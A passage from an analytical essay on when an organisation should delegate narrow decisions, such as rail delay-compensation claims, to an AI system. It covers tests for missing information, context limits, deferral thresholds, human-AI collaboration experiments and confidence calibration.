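An organisation with years of past decisions can look for missing information statistically. It is tempting to compare accuracy: if the formula beats the experts, surely the experts know nothing extra. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, show why that is a mistake. Suppose an outcome Y depends on a recorded feature X and an unrecorded one, U:

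Y = X + U + noise.

An algorithm that has only X predicts X. An expert who observes both may use them crudely, noting only whether each is positive or negative, so that the expert's prediction is

sign(X) + sign(U) + noise.

The algorithm can easily be more accurate than the expert, because it uses X precisely and the expert doesn't. But the expert's prediction contains information about U that no algorithm could extract from X.

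The test that Alur and colleagues propose looks for that information directly. If experts add nothing to the recorded features, then among cases with the same features, their decisions should be unrelated to the outcomes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find pairs of cases with identical recorded features, or nearly identical ones.
2. For each pair, flip a coin, and on heads swap the two decisions that the experts made.
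3. Count the errors in the shuffled data, and repeat the shuffling many times.
4. Find the share of shuffled data sets with fewer errors than the real one, breaking ties at random. This share is the p-value, and a very small one means that the experts were distinguishing between cases that look the same on file.

The team applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score based on nine recorded characteristics, helps emergency physicians decide whether to admit such patients. An admission counted as correct if the patient later needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or returned to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

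The physicians admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had one of those outcomes, and were correct 55% of the time. A simple rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 was correct 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients in danger, compared with the physicians' 99%. A hospital looking only at these figures might conclude that it could automate the decision.

The shuffling test gave a different result. With a yes-or-no decision, a swap changes the number of errors only if the physicians admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. Of 1,000 pairs with identical characteristics, 44 met both conditions. The physicians had admitted the right patient in 42 of these pairs and the wrong one in two. If they had known nothing beyond the nine characteristics, the split would have been close to even. They may, for example, have asked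 patients about blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but aren't part of the score and may not be in the patient's record.

Alur and colleagues take this as a reason for physicians and algorithms to work together. A hospital could also add a question about blood thinners to the form and run the test again. If the physicians no longer do better than chance within matched pairs, the form now captures whatever they were using that a sample of that size can detect. The test doesn't show how much the extra information improves decisions. Only 44 pairs in 1,000 were informative, partly because the physicians admitted nearly everyone.

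The rail operator would have to adapt the procedure because it would find hardly any identical pairs among passengers' letters. Alur and colleagues allow for this by matching cases on an algorithm's prediction instead of their features. The operator could pair claims to which the AI system gave the same answer with the same confidence, and check whether the clerks' decisions still help to predict which claims were valid. This version can't distinguish a fact missing from the input from one the model failed to use, so the operator would still have to read the claims.

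The operator also needs a ground truth to predict that doesn't come from the clerks. If it treats the clerk's original decision as correct, the test will always show that clerks have special knowledge. A supervisor could provide that ground truth by investigating a sample of cases afresh, with access to the helpline and station logs. The team acknowledges a related problem in medicine, where admitting a patient can prevent the bad outcome, so the outcome isn't independent of the decision.

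### Rating the input itself

The tests so far need either past decisions or people's time. A cheaper method is to have a second model read each input and judge whether it contains enough information for the decision. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines an input as sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible, definite answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

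The rater doesn't need the right answer, so an organisation can use it on live cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model of the time, agreed with hand-made labels on 93% of 115 difficult pairs of questions and documents after seeing one worked example. Checking whether the known answer appeared in the text matched the labels on 81%. For a delay claim, the operator should ask the rater to name the document that settles each point the compensation rules require. If asked only whether the file is sufficient, the rater would have to guess what the rules require.

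Joren and colleagues also found that when the input was insufficient, the 2024 models often gave a wrong answer when they should have declined to answer. Supplying documents made the models more likely to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents and 19% with them. Some of that change is welcome, because the documents often contained the answer, but the models also became more willing to answer when the documents did not contain it.

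Those models are long out of date, and newer ones may behave better. The operator can test this by taking 100 complete claims, deleting the document that decides each one, and counting how often the system pays or refuses when it should report that something is missing. The operator should also give the system a way to report missing documents, because a model that can only output "pay" or "refuse" will produce one of them even for an empty file.

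Counting only wrong answers would understate how often the input is insufficient. The 2024 models correctly answered between 35% and 62% of questions with insufficient input, sometimes from general knowledge and sometimes by luck, since a guess on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right. Lucky answers are especially likely in narrow decisions. If 70% of claims are valid, a system that lacks the deciding fact and always pays will be right 70% of the time. Joren and colleagues improved accuracy by using both the sufficiency rating and the model's own confidence to choose which questions to leave unanswered, a form of routing by confidence.

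A rater can detect missing information only if something in the input points to it. It will notice that a claim has no arrival time, for example, because the rules refer to one. But if the file contains a valid ticket, a recorded delay and rules that cover both, the rater will call the input sufficient even if the passenger has already accepted a free taxi from the station manager. To find a "broken leg" fact like this, the operator needs one of the methods that draw on what people know.

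### Reading the reasons for overrides

Clerks who see the system's answer but decide the claim themselves will sometimes overrule it. If they have to give a reason each time, the operator gets a running record that can help show what is missing from the model's input. It is useful to sort the reasons into facts that are not on file, facts on file that the model missed or misread, and disagreements about what a rule means.

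Suppose clerks handle 5,000 claims this way and override 300. In 60 of the overrides the clerk cites a fact that isn't on file, and a supervisor confirms that in 45 of those the fact was true and changed the right answer. The right answer therefore depends on a missing fact in at least 0.9% of claims. The real share could be higher, because clerks in a hurry accept answers they would otherwise question, and a clerk with a hunch may be unable to explain it and write only "doesn't look right". Polanyi's point applies to this test more than to any other, since the test relies entirely on what people can put into words.

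The supervisor's check is essential because people see too many broken-leg exceptions. A 1989 review in *Science* by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl found that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula generally did worse than if they had followed it. A real broken leg is rare, beyond dispute and plainly relevant. "The passenger sounded honest on the phone" may not be on file, but it hardly meets that standard.

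The operator should collect these reasons before it delegates. Once the system's decisions take effect without a clerk, nobody will override them, and the main evidence about missing facts will come from appeals, which passengers who were paid by mistake won't file.

### How much input a model can use

Even if everything on file fits in the model's context window, the model may be able to use only a much smaller amount reliably. Vendors advertise windows of about a million tokens for several current models, enough for more than 150 delay claims of 6,000 tokens each.

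A model can miss information that is in its input. In the 2023 paper *Lost in the Middle*, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right about 76% of the time when that document came first and 54% when it was in the middle. It scored 56% without any documents, so supplying the documents with the answer in the middle was slightly worse than supplying none. A year later, tests with the RULER suite showed that only about half of the models advertised as handling 32,000 tokens or more performed acceptably at 32,000.

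Newer models are far better. In February 2026, Anthropic reported results on a test that hides eight very similar requests in a long conversation and asks the model for the reply to one of them. At a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, compared with 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released a few months earlier. Stronger models have since replaced both. The task is similar to finding the right journey in the file of a passenger who travels every day, though a delay claim should need only a small fraction of a million tokens.

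Irrelevant text can also do harm when it fits easily in the model's context window. Bakal (2026), in *Knowledge Activation*, describes "context rot", a decline in a model's performance as its window fills with redundant material. The evidence comes from programming, where many teams keep a file of background notes for their AI systems. One study that Bakal cites found that such files cut running time by 28% and token use by 16%. Another found that they lowered the success rate and raised costs by more than 20%. Bakal, who has designed a format for such notes, attributes the conflict to poorly structured files. The studies also measured different things, and a model that finishes sooner may still be wrong more often.

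The operator can measure the usable window on its own claims by taking 200 that the model decides correctly from a short file and adding genuine but irrelevant documents until each input reaches 20,000 tokens, then 100,000, then 500,000. At each length, it tests the deciding document at the beginning, in the middle and at the end. It should also rerun the short versions, because a model's answers vary a little from run to run. If the model still decides all 200 claims correctly at a given length and position, its failure rate there is probably below 1.5%.

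Long inputs cost more, but the amounts are modest for a decision like this one. If the operator attached 150,000 tokens of correspondence to every claim, Claude Haiku 5.5's higher price for long prompts would apply, and the input would cost 7.5 cents per claim. With Claude Opus 5.5 it would cost 60 cents per claim, or $60,000 a year. If each error costs $40, the extra correspondence would have to reduce the error rate by 1.5 percentage points to justify the 60 cents, which is unlikely if most of it concerns other journeys.

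The usual alternative is retrieval, in which a search program picks out the passages that seem relevant and passes only those to the model. This keeps the input short, but the search may miss the passage that matters, and the model then decides without it. In one of the question sets that Joren and colleagues studied, each question came with 20 fixed passages, and their rater judged the input insufficient for 55% of questions. Allowing longer inputs raised the share of sufficient inputs modestly between 2,000 and 6,000 tokens, and hardly at all between 6,000 and 10,000.

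Kirchdorfer and colleagues add that retrieval may be unsuited to rules that apply across topics. For example, a search for "invoice price difference" may not return a policy about medical equipment. The operator should therefore compare how often the search misses the deciding passage with how often the model overlooks it in the full file. For a delay claim, there is little reason not to combine full input and retrieval. The compensation rules run to a few pages, so the model can have all of them every time, and the claims system can look up the train and the booking by number instead of searching for similar wording.

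### Systems that search and ask

Many current systems can query a database or ask someone a question before they answer. The deciding fact doesn't have to be in the prompt if such a system can obtain it and does so.

Microsoft tested whether an AI system could gather the information it needed for a medical diagnosis. The system, Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), organises a language model's work on a case as a discussion among simulated experts. *Science* published the study in October 2026. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes how the system first chooses what to ask about the patient's history, then orders tests and revises its hypotheses as the results come in. Earlier comparisons usually gave the machine a complete write-up, but Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, said that no patient had ever arrived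 "with a nice summary".

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 cases from a database of emergency admissions, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. At estimated prices, the system's tests cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians'.

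An earlier version of the research, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), shows more clearly what good questions contribute. A separate "gatekeeper" model held the case file and revealed a finding only on request. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft’s MAI-DxO boosts AI diagnostic accuracy and cuts costs*, OpenAI's o3 model alone diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly at an average cost of $7,850 in tests and consultations. With MAI-DxO organising its work, o3 reached 79.9% at $2,397. So o3 alone could usually find the deciding fact by ordering many tests, and better organisation mainly lowered the cost.

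In one case, though, a standard model pursued antibiotic poisoning as a possible cause, ordered $3,431 of tests and reached the wrong diagnosis. MAI-DxO reached the correct one for $795 after it asked about exposure to toxins and the answer revealed that the patient had swallowed hand sanitiser, a decisive fact missing from its initial input.

The results are weaker evidence about facts that nobody recorded. Doctors had already solved and written up the journal's cases. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* notes that the emergency cases, too, were limited to patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and that the program supplying the answers could generate one when the file had none. An invented answer can be plausible, but it contains no information about that patient. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency files also corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13. Microsoft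 plans a trial in a Boston hospital in which patients will deal with the system directly, which will be a much better test of whether it can get information from patients that isn't on file.

An organisation can run a small version of the experiment. The rail operator takes 200 old claims whose deciding facts it knows, and gives the system only what each passenger first sent in. The system can search the operator's databases and question a person who plays the passenger and has the full file. If the file doesn't contain an answer, that person should reply "I don't know" rather than make one up. The operator records how often the system finds the deciding fact, how many questions it asks first, and how long it takes.

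Asking questions has two weaknesses in claims work that matter less in medicine. Each question may add days to the decision, because a passenger has to read an email and reply. Passengers also may not answer truthfully if the truth would lose them money, whereas a patient generally wants the doctor to get it right.

### An arbitration and a phone call

In arbitration, two parties agree to have a private arbitrator, instead of a court, settle their dispute. In a documents-only case, the arbitrator holds no hearing and decides based on the parties' filings. The American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for such cases in November 2025, starting with construction disputes. The system analyses the filings and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing, so this is assistance rather than delegation.

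Under this procedure, the arbitrator may consider only what the parties have filed, so every fact the decision may use is on record. An arbitrator who happened to know something else about the building site would have to set it aside, so an insider could use no more than an outsider. The parties accept that someone who forgets to file an important letter may lose because of it. The association still needs to test whether the documents fit in the model's context window and whether the model uses them properly, since a construction dispute can involve thousands of pages of drawings, invoices and emails. It can do all of this testing with files it already has.

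A delay claim has no such boundary. Suppose a passenger's train is cancelled and another leaves 20 minutes later. The passenger calls the operator's helpline, hears that the next train is full, and takes the one after it, arriving 70 minutes late. Nobody makes a note of the call. Under the operator's rules, a passenger who could reasonably have caught an earlier train isn't entitled to compensation, and the train database shows that the earlier train ran. The AI system refuses the claim, which is the right decision given the information it has.

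A sufficiency rater would approve this input, and removing parts of it would not reveal that information is missing. A clerk might get the claim right because a colleague on the helpline had mentioned sending people to the later train all afternoon. The comparison with an insider could then expose the gap, as could an override with a written reason. The statistical test could also expose it if there were enough such claims.

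Suppose an unrecorded call changes the right answer in 1% of claims, or 1,000 a year, and the system gets all of these claims wrong while the clerks get half right. These mistakes then account for one percentage point of the system's 5% error rate and half a percentage point of the clerks' 4%. One remedy is to ask every passenger whether staff advised them which train to take, and to pay those who say yes. That would correct up to 1,000 wrong refusals. But if more than 1,000 other passengers learned to say yes too, the wrong payments would outnumber the corrected refusals. If each kind of error costs $40, the operator and its passengers would then be worse off overall.

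The better remedy is to record the advice when staff give it. If the helpline takes 20,000 calls a year about disrupted journeys and a note takes 30 seconds, the notes cost $6,000 in working time. They would prevent 1,000 wrong decisions by the system, a benefit of $40,000, and cut its error rate to 4%. They would also cut the clerks' error rate to 3.5%, because the clerks currently hear about only half of these calls.

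## Which cases should the machine decide, and which should go to a person?

Some claims are harder to decide than others, even when every relevant fact is on file. An AI system may be right nearly every time when a train was cancelled and the ticket is clear, but little better than chance when a passenger changed routes halfway. Delegating some claims can therefore work better than delegating all or none, provided they are the ones the system is likely to decide correctly.

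### Chow's rule

The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should decline to answer in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). In the form given by *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, the machine should abstain when the expected loss from its answer exceeds the cost of abstaining. If p is the probability that the system's answer is right, and r is the cost of sending the case to a person, the rule is:

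automate if (1 − p) × L < r, which is the same as p > 1 − r / L.

For the rail operator, r is the clerk's total cost of $7.60 a claim. The system's five cents don't count, because the system has to read the claim anyway to produce a confidence. The threshold is 1 − $7.60 / $40, or 81%. So letting the system decide is still cheaper when it has a one in six chance of being wrong.

Suppose there are 5,000 claims a year on which the system is right only 60% of the time. They account for 2,000 of its 5,000 errors. Clerks find these claims hard too, and get 10% wrong. Sending them to clerks costs $30,000 in working time and prevents 1,500 errors, worth $60,000. The overall error rate falls from 5% to 3.5%, below the 4% that clerks achieve when they decide every claim. The operator also pays for only a twentieth of the clerk time needed to decide them all.

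This works only if the system tends to be less confident about the claims it gets wrong. If the operator sent clerks 5,000 claims chosen at random, their review would reduce the errors in those claims from 250 to 200. Preventing those 50 errors would cost $30,000, or $600 each.

The cost r also depends on how busy the clerks are. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, replace r with a cost that accounts for the queue, because each case sent to a person can delay others. If one more claim in the queue costs other passengers $2 in waiting, r rises to $9.60 and the threshold falls to 76%. The system should therefore decide some claims on a busy day that it would send to a clerk on a quiet day.

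Saketos and colleagues also address a problem with learning the system's accuracy from live cases. The organisation finds out whether an answer was right only if a person reviews the case. A few lucky answers at one confidence level can make that level look reliable, and if the organisation then accepts every answer at that level without review, it never discovers the mistake. Their algorithm avoids this by assuming low accuracy at each level until enough reviewed cases show otherwise. It relies on reviewers always being right, but clerks sometimes make mistakes.

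### Learning to defer

An average error rate for clerks doesn't show which cases they handle well. Learning to defer is a family of methods that also estimate how likely the person is to be right in each case. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the idea to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) gave a method that uses samples of an expert's decisions to train a classifier, which predicts the answer, together with a "rejector", which passes cases to the expert.

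If e_H is now the clerk's error rate on claims like this one, the rule becomes:

automate if p > 1 − e_H − c_H / L.

If the system is 78% likely to be right on each of two claims, its expected loss is $8.80 on each. The first claim has a smudged photograph of a ticket, and clerks get such claims wrong 2% of the time. Sending it to a clerk has an expected cost of $6.80, so a clerk should decide it. The second depends on an ambiguous rule that clerks get wrong 25% of the time. Sending it to a clerk has an expected cost of $16, so the system should decide it, even though it is no more likely to be right than on the first claim.

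As L grows, the clerk's wages matter less and the rule approaches a comparison of accuracy alone. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that, when only accuracy matters and there are several experts to choose from, the machine should answer if its chance of being right is at least as high as the best expert's.

The rail operator probably can't estimate e_H for individual claims, but it can for a dozen types of claim if a supervisor establishes the right answers on a sample of each. That would capture much of the benefit without training a model.

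Handing the whole decision to a person can also waste information the machine has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a medical example in which a model sees a patient's vital signs and only a human expert can obtain the oral history. The right answer depends on both, and no division of cases between the model and the expert is right more than half the time. If the expert gives the history to the model, the model is always right. Similarly, a clerk might spend two minutes phoning a station and entering the reply, at a cost of $1.20, and the system would then apply the rules.

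### An experiment in fact-checking

These rules leave open whether the person should see the machine's answer. Seeing it may change how well the person decides. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) measures that effect and uses it to work out which cases to automate. An August 2026 revision covers a newer model.

In their experiment, people and an AI system judged whether statements were true. Let x be the system's calibrated probability that a statement is true. If the system decides alone, it answers "true" when x is above 50% and "false" when x is below, so its accuracy is the larger of x and 1 − x, written max{x, 1 − x}. The function V(x) is the share of statements that people classify correctly when they are told x. To get the most right answers, the organisation should

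automate if V(x) < max{x, 1 − x}.

People who combined evidence perfectly would never do worse than the system alone, because they could always adopt its answer. Automation helps only because people in practice sometimes override a good answer with a worse one.

The team estimated V(x) in July 2024 with 1,501 American adults, who judged 30 statements each. The statements came from a database built on Wikipedia, and 65.4% were true. Participants saw a probability from GPT-4o, which had no internet access, and could search the web themselves. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance to win $20.

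Participants helped most when the model was unsure. When the model gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, they were right 62% of the time, 12 points better than the model. At 81%, they were right 79% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by following the model. Participants and the model were equally accurate at 33% and 69%, so the best policy was to let the model answer "false" below 33% and "true" above 69%, and to send the statements in between to people along with the model's probability.

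Participants lost accuracy mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The team calculated that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, whereas getting people to weigh the model's probability properly would add only 0.1. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model gave it a 100% probability of being true than when it gave 50%, but this only modestly affected the quality of their judgements.

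The team used V(x) to predict the accuracy of policies that nobody had tried. In September 2024 it tested those predictions on 2,000 new participants. Each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies.

| Who decides | Accuracy from stage one | Accuracy in stage two |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People, shown the model's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People, shown one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
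| GPT-4o alone | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Selective automation, people shown nothing about each statement | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Selective automation, people shown the model's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The stage-one figure for people shown the model's probability is a measurement, and GPT-4o's accuracy needed no participants. The other stage-one figures are predictions, all within 1.6 points of the result. The largest error was for people alone, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for GPT-4o were also somewhat easier for them. That goes against the method's main assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are told. The error was too small to change the ranking of the main policies.

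Selective automation beat GPT-4o alone by 1.6 points, so people contributed something. Showing them the model's probability added only 0.2 points to selective automation, a difference that could be chance. It also took about 25% more of their time, averaged over all statements, partly because people received more statements under that policy. An organisation could reasonably start with the simpler arrangement of giving people the doubtful cases without the system's answer.

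The gains are small partly because the people weren't very good at the task. Someone who called every statement true would have been right 65.4% of the time, only a few points less than participants scored on their own.

### What a stronger model changes

Since V(x) describes people, the team could combine it with a newer model's probabilities without rerunning the experiment. It did so for GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, on 5,000 of the statements.

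| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People, shown the model's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Selective automation | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Gain over the model alone, in percentage points | 2.3 | 0.4 |

People still decide about one statement in seven, but most of these are near the edges of the middle zone, where people are barely better than the model. To gain one more right answer, the organisation pays for about 20 human decisions with GPT-4o and about 35 with Sol. At the rail operator's $6 a decision, preventing one error with Sol would cost roughly $210, far more than the $40 the error costs.

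Having people decide every case while seeing Sol's probability would be worse still. It would take the most labour and be 3.4 points less accurate than Sol alone.

Even the gain of 0.4 points is doubtful. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the database, and for 12 of them the database was wrong or the statement was ambiguous. The calculation also assumes that people would do as well on the statements that are hard for Sol as they did on those that were hard for GPT-4o. But Sol is the newer model, and the statements that are still hard for it are probably harder for people too.

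A claims office shouldn't copy these zones. The participants were members of the public, and trained clerks with access to the operator's records would probably have a much higher V(x). The statements were also politically neutral, so participants had little reason to want a particular answer. Radiologists in an earlier study by Agarwal and others made a different mistake. They gave too little weight to the AI's prediction but showed no sign of overconfidence in their own.

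The rule also counts all errors equally and treats people's time as free. If labour costs are included, an organisation should send a case to a person only when the person's advantage, V(x) − max{x, 1 − x}, is greater than c_H / L. For the rail operator, that threshold is $6 / $40, or 15 points. The fact-checkers' advantage was about 12 points when the model was at 50%, so clerks no better than they were shouldn't get any claims. If clerks are right on about 90% of the claims where the system is right on 60%, their advantage is 30 points, and their review is well worth what it costs.

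### When people choose what to hand over

Sometimes a person decides which cases to give the machine before it has seen them. A clerk might keep the claims from season-ticket holders and hand over the rest. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies this arrangement. In the model, the person sees some features of a case and the machine sees others. The person can't distinguish between cases that share the features they see, so they hand over all of those cases or none, depending on whether they or the machine does better on them on average.

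The worked example has 16 equally likely cases in a grid of four rows and four columns. The person is given only the row, and the machine is given only the column. The right answer in each case is a number, and the loss is the squared difference between that number and the answer given. In one row the right answer is always 40, so the person needs no help there. In the other three rows, the right answer depends mainly on the column.

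A machine built to minimise its loss over all 16 cases has to account for the row of 40s, which makes its answers in the other rows less accurate. People keep that row and hand over the other three, and the average loss of person and machine together is 54.5. If the designer ignores the row that people will keep, the combined loss drops to 5.3. The redesigned machine does worse when tested alone, with an average loss of 268 compared with 202 for the original. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the gap in combined performance between the two designs can be arbitrarily large, and that finding the best design is computationally hard in general.

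An operator that buys a model has less freedom to redesign it, but can choose among models and write their instructions. It should compare the models on the claims that clerks will hand over. A model that gets 7% of all claims wrong may be the better choice if most of its errors are on season-ticket claims and clerks decide those themselves.

A claim's visible features can also be misleading about how hard it is to decide. Clerks may hand the system every claim under $20 because small claims look simple, but some of them depend on the hardest rules about missed connections. The operator can guard against this by letting the system return a claim to the clerks when its confidence is too low.

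### When advice repeats what the person already knows

In the fact-checking experiment, people could search the web and GPT-4o could not, so they had fairly different evidence. Their assessments were only weakly correlated. But a clerk who reads the same ticket and rules as the system may feel doubly sure when both conclude that the claim is invalid, although both relied on the same documents.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse this mistake mathematically. They call the share of the AI's information that the person already has the overlap, λ. The person in their model treats the AI's advice as independent evidence, and so counts the shared part twice. Let t, h and a be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, of the person's information and of the AI's information. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a higher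 number means better information. The advice makes the person's decisions worse on average if

λ > 1/2 and a < (t + h)(2λ − 1).

Suppose t and h both equal 1, and the person already knows two-thirds of the AI's information. Advice from the AI does harm if the AI's precision is below about 0.67. Between 0.67 and about 1.1, the person with advice does better than either alone, and above 1.1 the AI does best alone. If the person already knows more than three-quarters of the AI's information, advice is never the best arrangement, so the organisation should let the person decide alone until the AI is more precise than the person, and then delegate to the AI.

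The harm in this example is modest. Weak advice raises the person's expected squared error by at most about 2% when the overlap is two-thirds, and by at most 12.5% when it is complete. The result is purely theoretical and depends on people ignoring the overlap entirely.

It is still relevant to narrow decisions, because when the file contains everything clerks know, the system's information tends to overlap heavily with theirs. The system's answer then adds little that a careful clerk couldn't get from the same file. This is another reason to send doubtful claims to clerks without the system's answer. The operator could test this by showing clerks the answer on half of the doubtful claims and comparing the error rates.

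### Getting a usable confidence

The thresholds above all need a probability, which an organisation can get from a language model in several ways. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the most direct signal is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its own answer. Agarwal and colleagues used this with GPT-4o, comparing the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next word. Many commercial models no longer provide these numbers, so an organisation can instead ask the model to state its confidence, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Ten runs of a small model on a delay claim would cost only about a cent.

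*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods on 1,953 answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. It measured calibration and ranking separately. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the share of answers that are right. Ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A ranking score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

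| Source of the confidence | Ranking | Calibration error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.61 | 29.9 |
| Stated confidence after Platt scaling | 0.61 | 3.4 |
| Stated confidence after isotonic regression | 0.64 | 0.9 |
| Another model asked to judge the answer | 0.53 | 11.0 |
| A small model trained to predict errors | 0.86 | 10.7 |

Platt scaling and isotonic regression are standard ways of recalibrating, which means converting stated confidences into realistic ones. As *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) notes, such methods leave the model's answers unchanged. The operator needs a sample of claims with known right answers, to which it fits a curve. With c for the stated confidence, Platt scaling uses

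log(p / (1 − p)) = A × log(c / (1 − c)) + B,

and chooses A and B to fit the sample. Suppose A is 0.8 and B is −0.6. A stated 99% then means about 96%, a stated 95% means 85%, and a stated 90% means 76%. To apply its threshold of 81%, the operator would send clerks every claim with a stated confidence below about 93%.

Isotonic regression fits a rising series of steps instead of a curve. It can follow irregular patterns more closely, but it gives many cases the same probability, so there are fewer thresholds to choose from.

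Recalibration can't fix a poor ranking of cases by confidence. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves that any strictly increasing conversion of the confidence scores, such as Platt scaling with a positive coefficient A, leaves the order of the cases unchanged. An operator that automates the most confident 80% of claims will therefore automate the same claims before and after recalibration. The operator can use recalibration to decide where to set the threshold and whether the confidence scores are good enough to use at all.

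A ranking of 0.61 is too weak for much selective automation. The separately trained model did far better. It estimates whether an answer is right from the question and answer alone, without access to the internals of the model that produced the answer. Hayes and colleagues also tested it on models that weren't used to train it. For four of them, about 100 labelled answers reduced its calibration error from 21–30 points to 5–8. The researchers deliberately chose questions that models often get wrong, so the operator has to measure the ranking on routine claims, which could be better or worse.

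It also has to recalibrate for each kind of decision. Shen tested 11 small open models on school science questions and on questions built around popular misconceptions. For one model, the correction that worked on the science questions was far too weak for the misconception questions, and thresholds didn't transfer either. So a calibration curve fitted to claims about late trains may be wrong for claims about lost luggage.

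A threshold can look safe on a sample by chance. Shen allows for this with a standard statistical limit, the Clopper–Pearson bound. If the system makes four errors in 200 sample claims above the threshold, the observed error rate is 2%, but the operator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 4.5%. An operator that tried several thresholds and kept the best needs a stricter bound. With 200 labelled questions for each test, Shen could guarantee an error rate below 20% for only three of 22 combinations of model and task, and below 10% for none. Stronger models would do better, but an operator that wants to guarantee an error rate below 1% or 2% should expect to label many hundreds of claims.

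### One-sided delegation

A single L works only if a wrong payment and a wrong refusal are equally bad. If they aren't, each outcome needs its own threshold. Let x be the calibrated probability that a claim is valid. Suppose a wrong payment costs $20, a wrong refusal costs $60, and sending a claim to a clerk costs $6, ignoring clerks' own mistakes. The system should pay if (1 − x) × $20 is less than $6, which means x is above 70%. It should refuse if x × $60 is less than $6, which means x is below 10%, and send all other claims to a clerk.

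Separate thresholds can help even when all mistakes are equally serious. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that Chow's single threshold is not the best choice when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and that using a separate threshold for each outcome gave a better balance of errors and abstentions in classifying remote-sensing images.

One-sided delegation goes further and removes one of the automatic outcomes. It makes sense when wrongly choosing that outcome costs so much that no available confidence is reliable enough. If a wrong refusal costs $1,200, the system should refuse only when the chance that the claim is valid is below 0.5%. To be 95% confident of that rate, the operator would have to check about 600 automatic refusals and find no mistakes. If it found one mistake, it would have to check about 950. Until then, it should let the system pay claims but never refuse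 them, which is the only arrangement some laws permit.

Suppose 70,000 of the operator's 100,000 claims are valid and the system pays 60,000 automatically, 1% of them wrongly. The operator keeps about 60% of the labour saving from full delegation, and the system doesn't wrongly refuse anyone. The operator has to look for the 600 wrong payments, since the people who received them won't appeal. It also has to watch for people who learn which claims get paid automatically and write theirs to match.

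The clerks' work also changes, because only about a quarter of the 40,000 claims left for them are valid, compared with 70% before. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect of such a change in their fact-checking task if GPT-4o could automate only "true" answers. They predicted that people would get 65.3% of the remaining statements right if they accounted for the lower share of true ones, compared with 61.2% if they judged as before. The operator should therefore tell clerks how the mix has changed.

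One-sided delegation saves little work if the safe outcome is rare. A research team screening abstracts would want the system to keep papers but never discard them, because reading an irrelevant paper takes only a few minutes, while the team may never notice that an important one was discarded. But if 95% of the abstracts are irrelevant, people would still have to screen at least that many.

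## How should the machine's decisions be compared with people's?

Break-even rates and confidence thresholds are only as reliable as the error rates used to set them. The rail operator's 4% and 5% are invented, but a real operator has to measure both. It can get very different figures for the same system, depending on what it treats as ground truth.

### What counts as the right answer

The easiest ground truth to obtain is the organisation's own past decisions. The operator can run the system on last year's claims overnight and count how often it agrees with the clerks. But the clerks got 4% of those claims wrong, so this comparison would count a system that never erred as wrong on 4% of claims and give a perfect score to one that copied every mistake.

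Even within one project, the machine's score depends on which human decisions it is compared with. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* tested GPT-4o on abstracts for a medical review. In such a review, people first keep the abstracts that look relevant, then read the full papers and make a final choice. GPT-4o kept every study on the final list. It kept between 58% and 100% of the abstracts that people had kept at the first stage, depending on the batch, and people rejected all the others after reading the full papers.

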